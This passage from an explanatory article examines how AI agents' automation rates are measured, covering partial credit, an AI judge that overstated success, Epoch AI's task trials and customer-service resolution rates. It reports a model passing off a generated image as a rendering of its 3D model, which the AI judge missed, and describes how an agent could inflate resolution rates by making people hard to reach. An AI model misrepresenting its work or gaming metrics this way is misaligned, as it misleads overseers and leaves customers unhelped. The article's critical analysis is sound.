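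The automation rate does not count partial success. A project counts as a failure even if the client could make the agent's floor plan acceptable by moving one wall, just as it would if an architect had to start again. A company deciding whether to use the agent would want to know how long the repairs take.

The evaluation also shows that an AI judge can miss errors that human evaluators catch. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept the work. After calibration on older models, it gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8 percent, compared with 8.3 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a rendering of its crude 3D model, which a judge could notice only by opening the model. A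 company that used AI to check its agents' work could similarly overstate the share automated by a factor of two or three.

### 82 percent of the work and none of the tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its own work and gave partial credit. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Unlike most freelance projects, they required the agent to gather context that a colleague would already have. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the two leading models averaged 65 percent of the points on Epoch's scoring rubric.

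In the November round, the best average rose to 82 percent, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2. But Hong (2026) found, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of the six models fully met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The same test could therefore support an advertiser's figure of 82 percent automated or a skeptic's figure of 0 percent.

Both would be accurate. If every task has ten requirements and the agent meets eight each time, it earns 80 percent of the points but finishes no tasks. Similarly, an agent can succeed at most steps without completing a run, as the earlier discussion of compounding explained. The number of tasks also matters. If the November round also had 11 tasks, a model that met the standard a fifth of the time would still have had about a 9 percent chance of meeting it on none.

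Earning the missing 18 percent of the points may take much more or less than 18 percent of the time. A wrong color in a chart takes a minute to fix. If an article misses the main finding, someone has to reread all the data to discover that, which is most of the work. Hong reports that models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes it less likely that an agent would ask for help when it needs it.

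An employer could measure the labor saved directly by timing two groups of similar tasks. In one, employees work as usual. In the other, they start from the agent's draft and bring it up to the normal standard, and their time includes checking parts that turn out to be right. If a task that normally takes ten hours takes six with the draft, the agent has saved 40 percent of the labor, whatever its score on the rubric.

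### When customers stop replying

In customer service, the share automated is called the resolution rate, the percentage of conversations that an AI agent settles without passing the customer to a person. Some vendors charge for each resolution, so the definition affects their revenue as well as their advertising. In 2025, Intercom charged 99 cents per resolution by its agent, Fin.

Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left after the agent's last answer without asking for more help. Zendesk, a competitor, waited until a conversation had been inactive for 72 hours and then had another language model judge whether the agent had solved the problem, without requiring the customer to confirm it.

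Suppose 100 customers write to an agent. Twenty confirm that it helped, 40 stop replying, and 40 ask for a person. The resolution rate is 60 percent if silence counts as a resolution and 20 percent if only confirmations count. If half of the silent customers got their answer and the other half gave up, the agent helped 40 percent of customers.

Counting only confirmations as successes would be unfair to the vendor, since most people who get a simple answer don't write back, but counting silence as success is worse. The agent can then raise its rate by making it hard to reach a person, because customers who would have asked for a person leave and are counted as successes. A business could test for this by checking whether the silent customers got in touch again about the same problem within a week, including by phone, and by calling a random sample of the rest to ask whether they had been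 helped.
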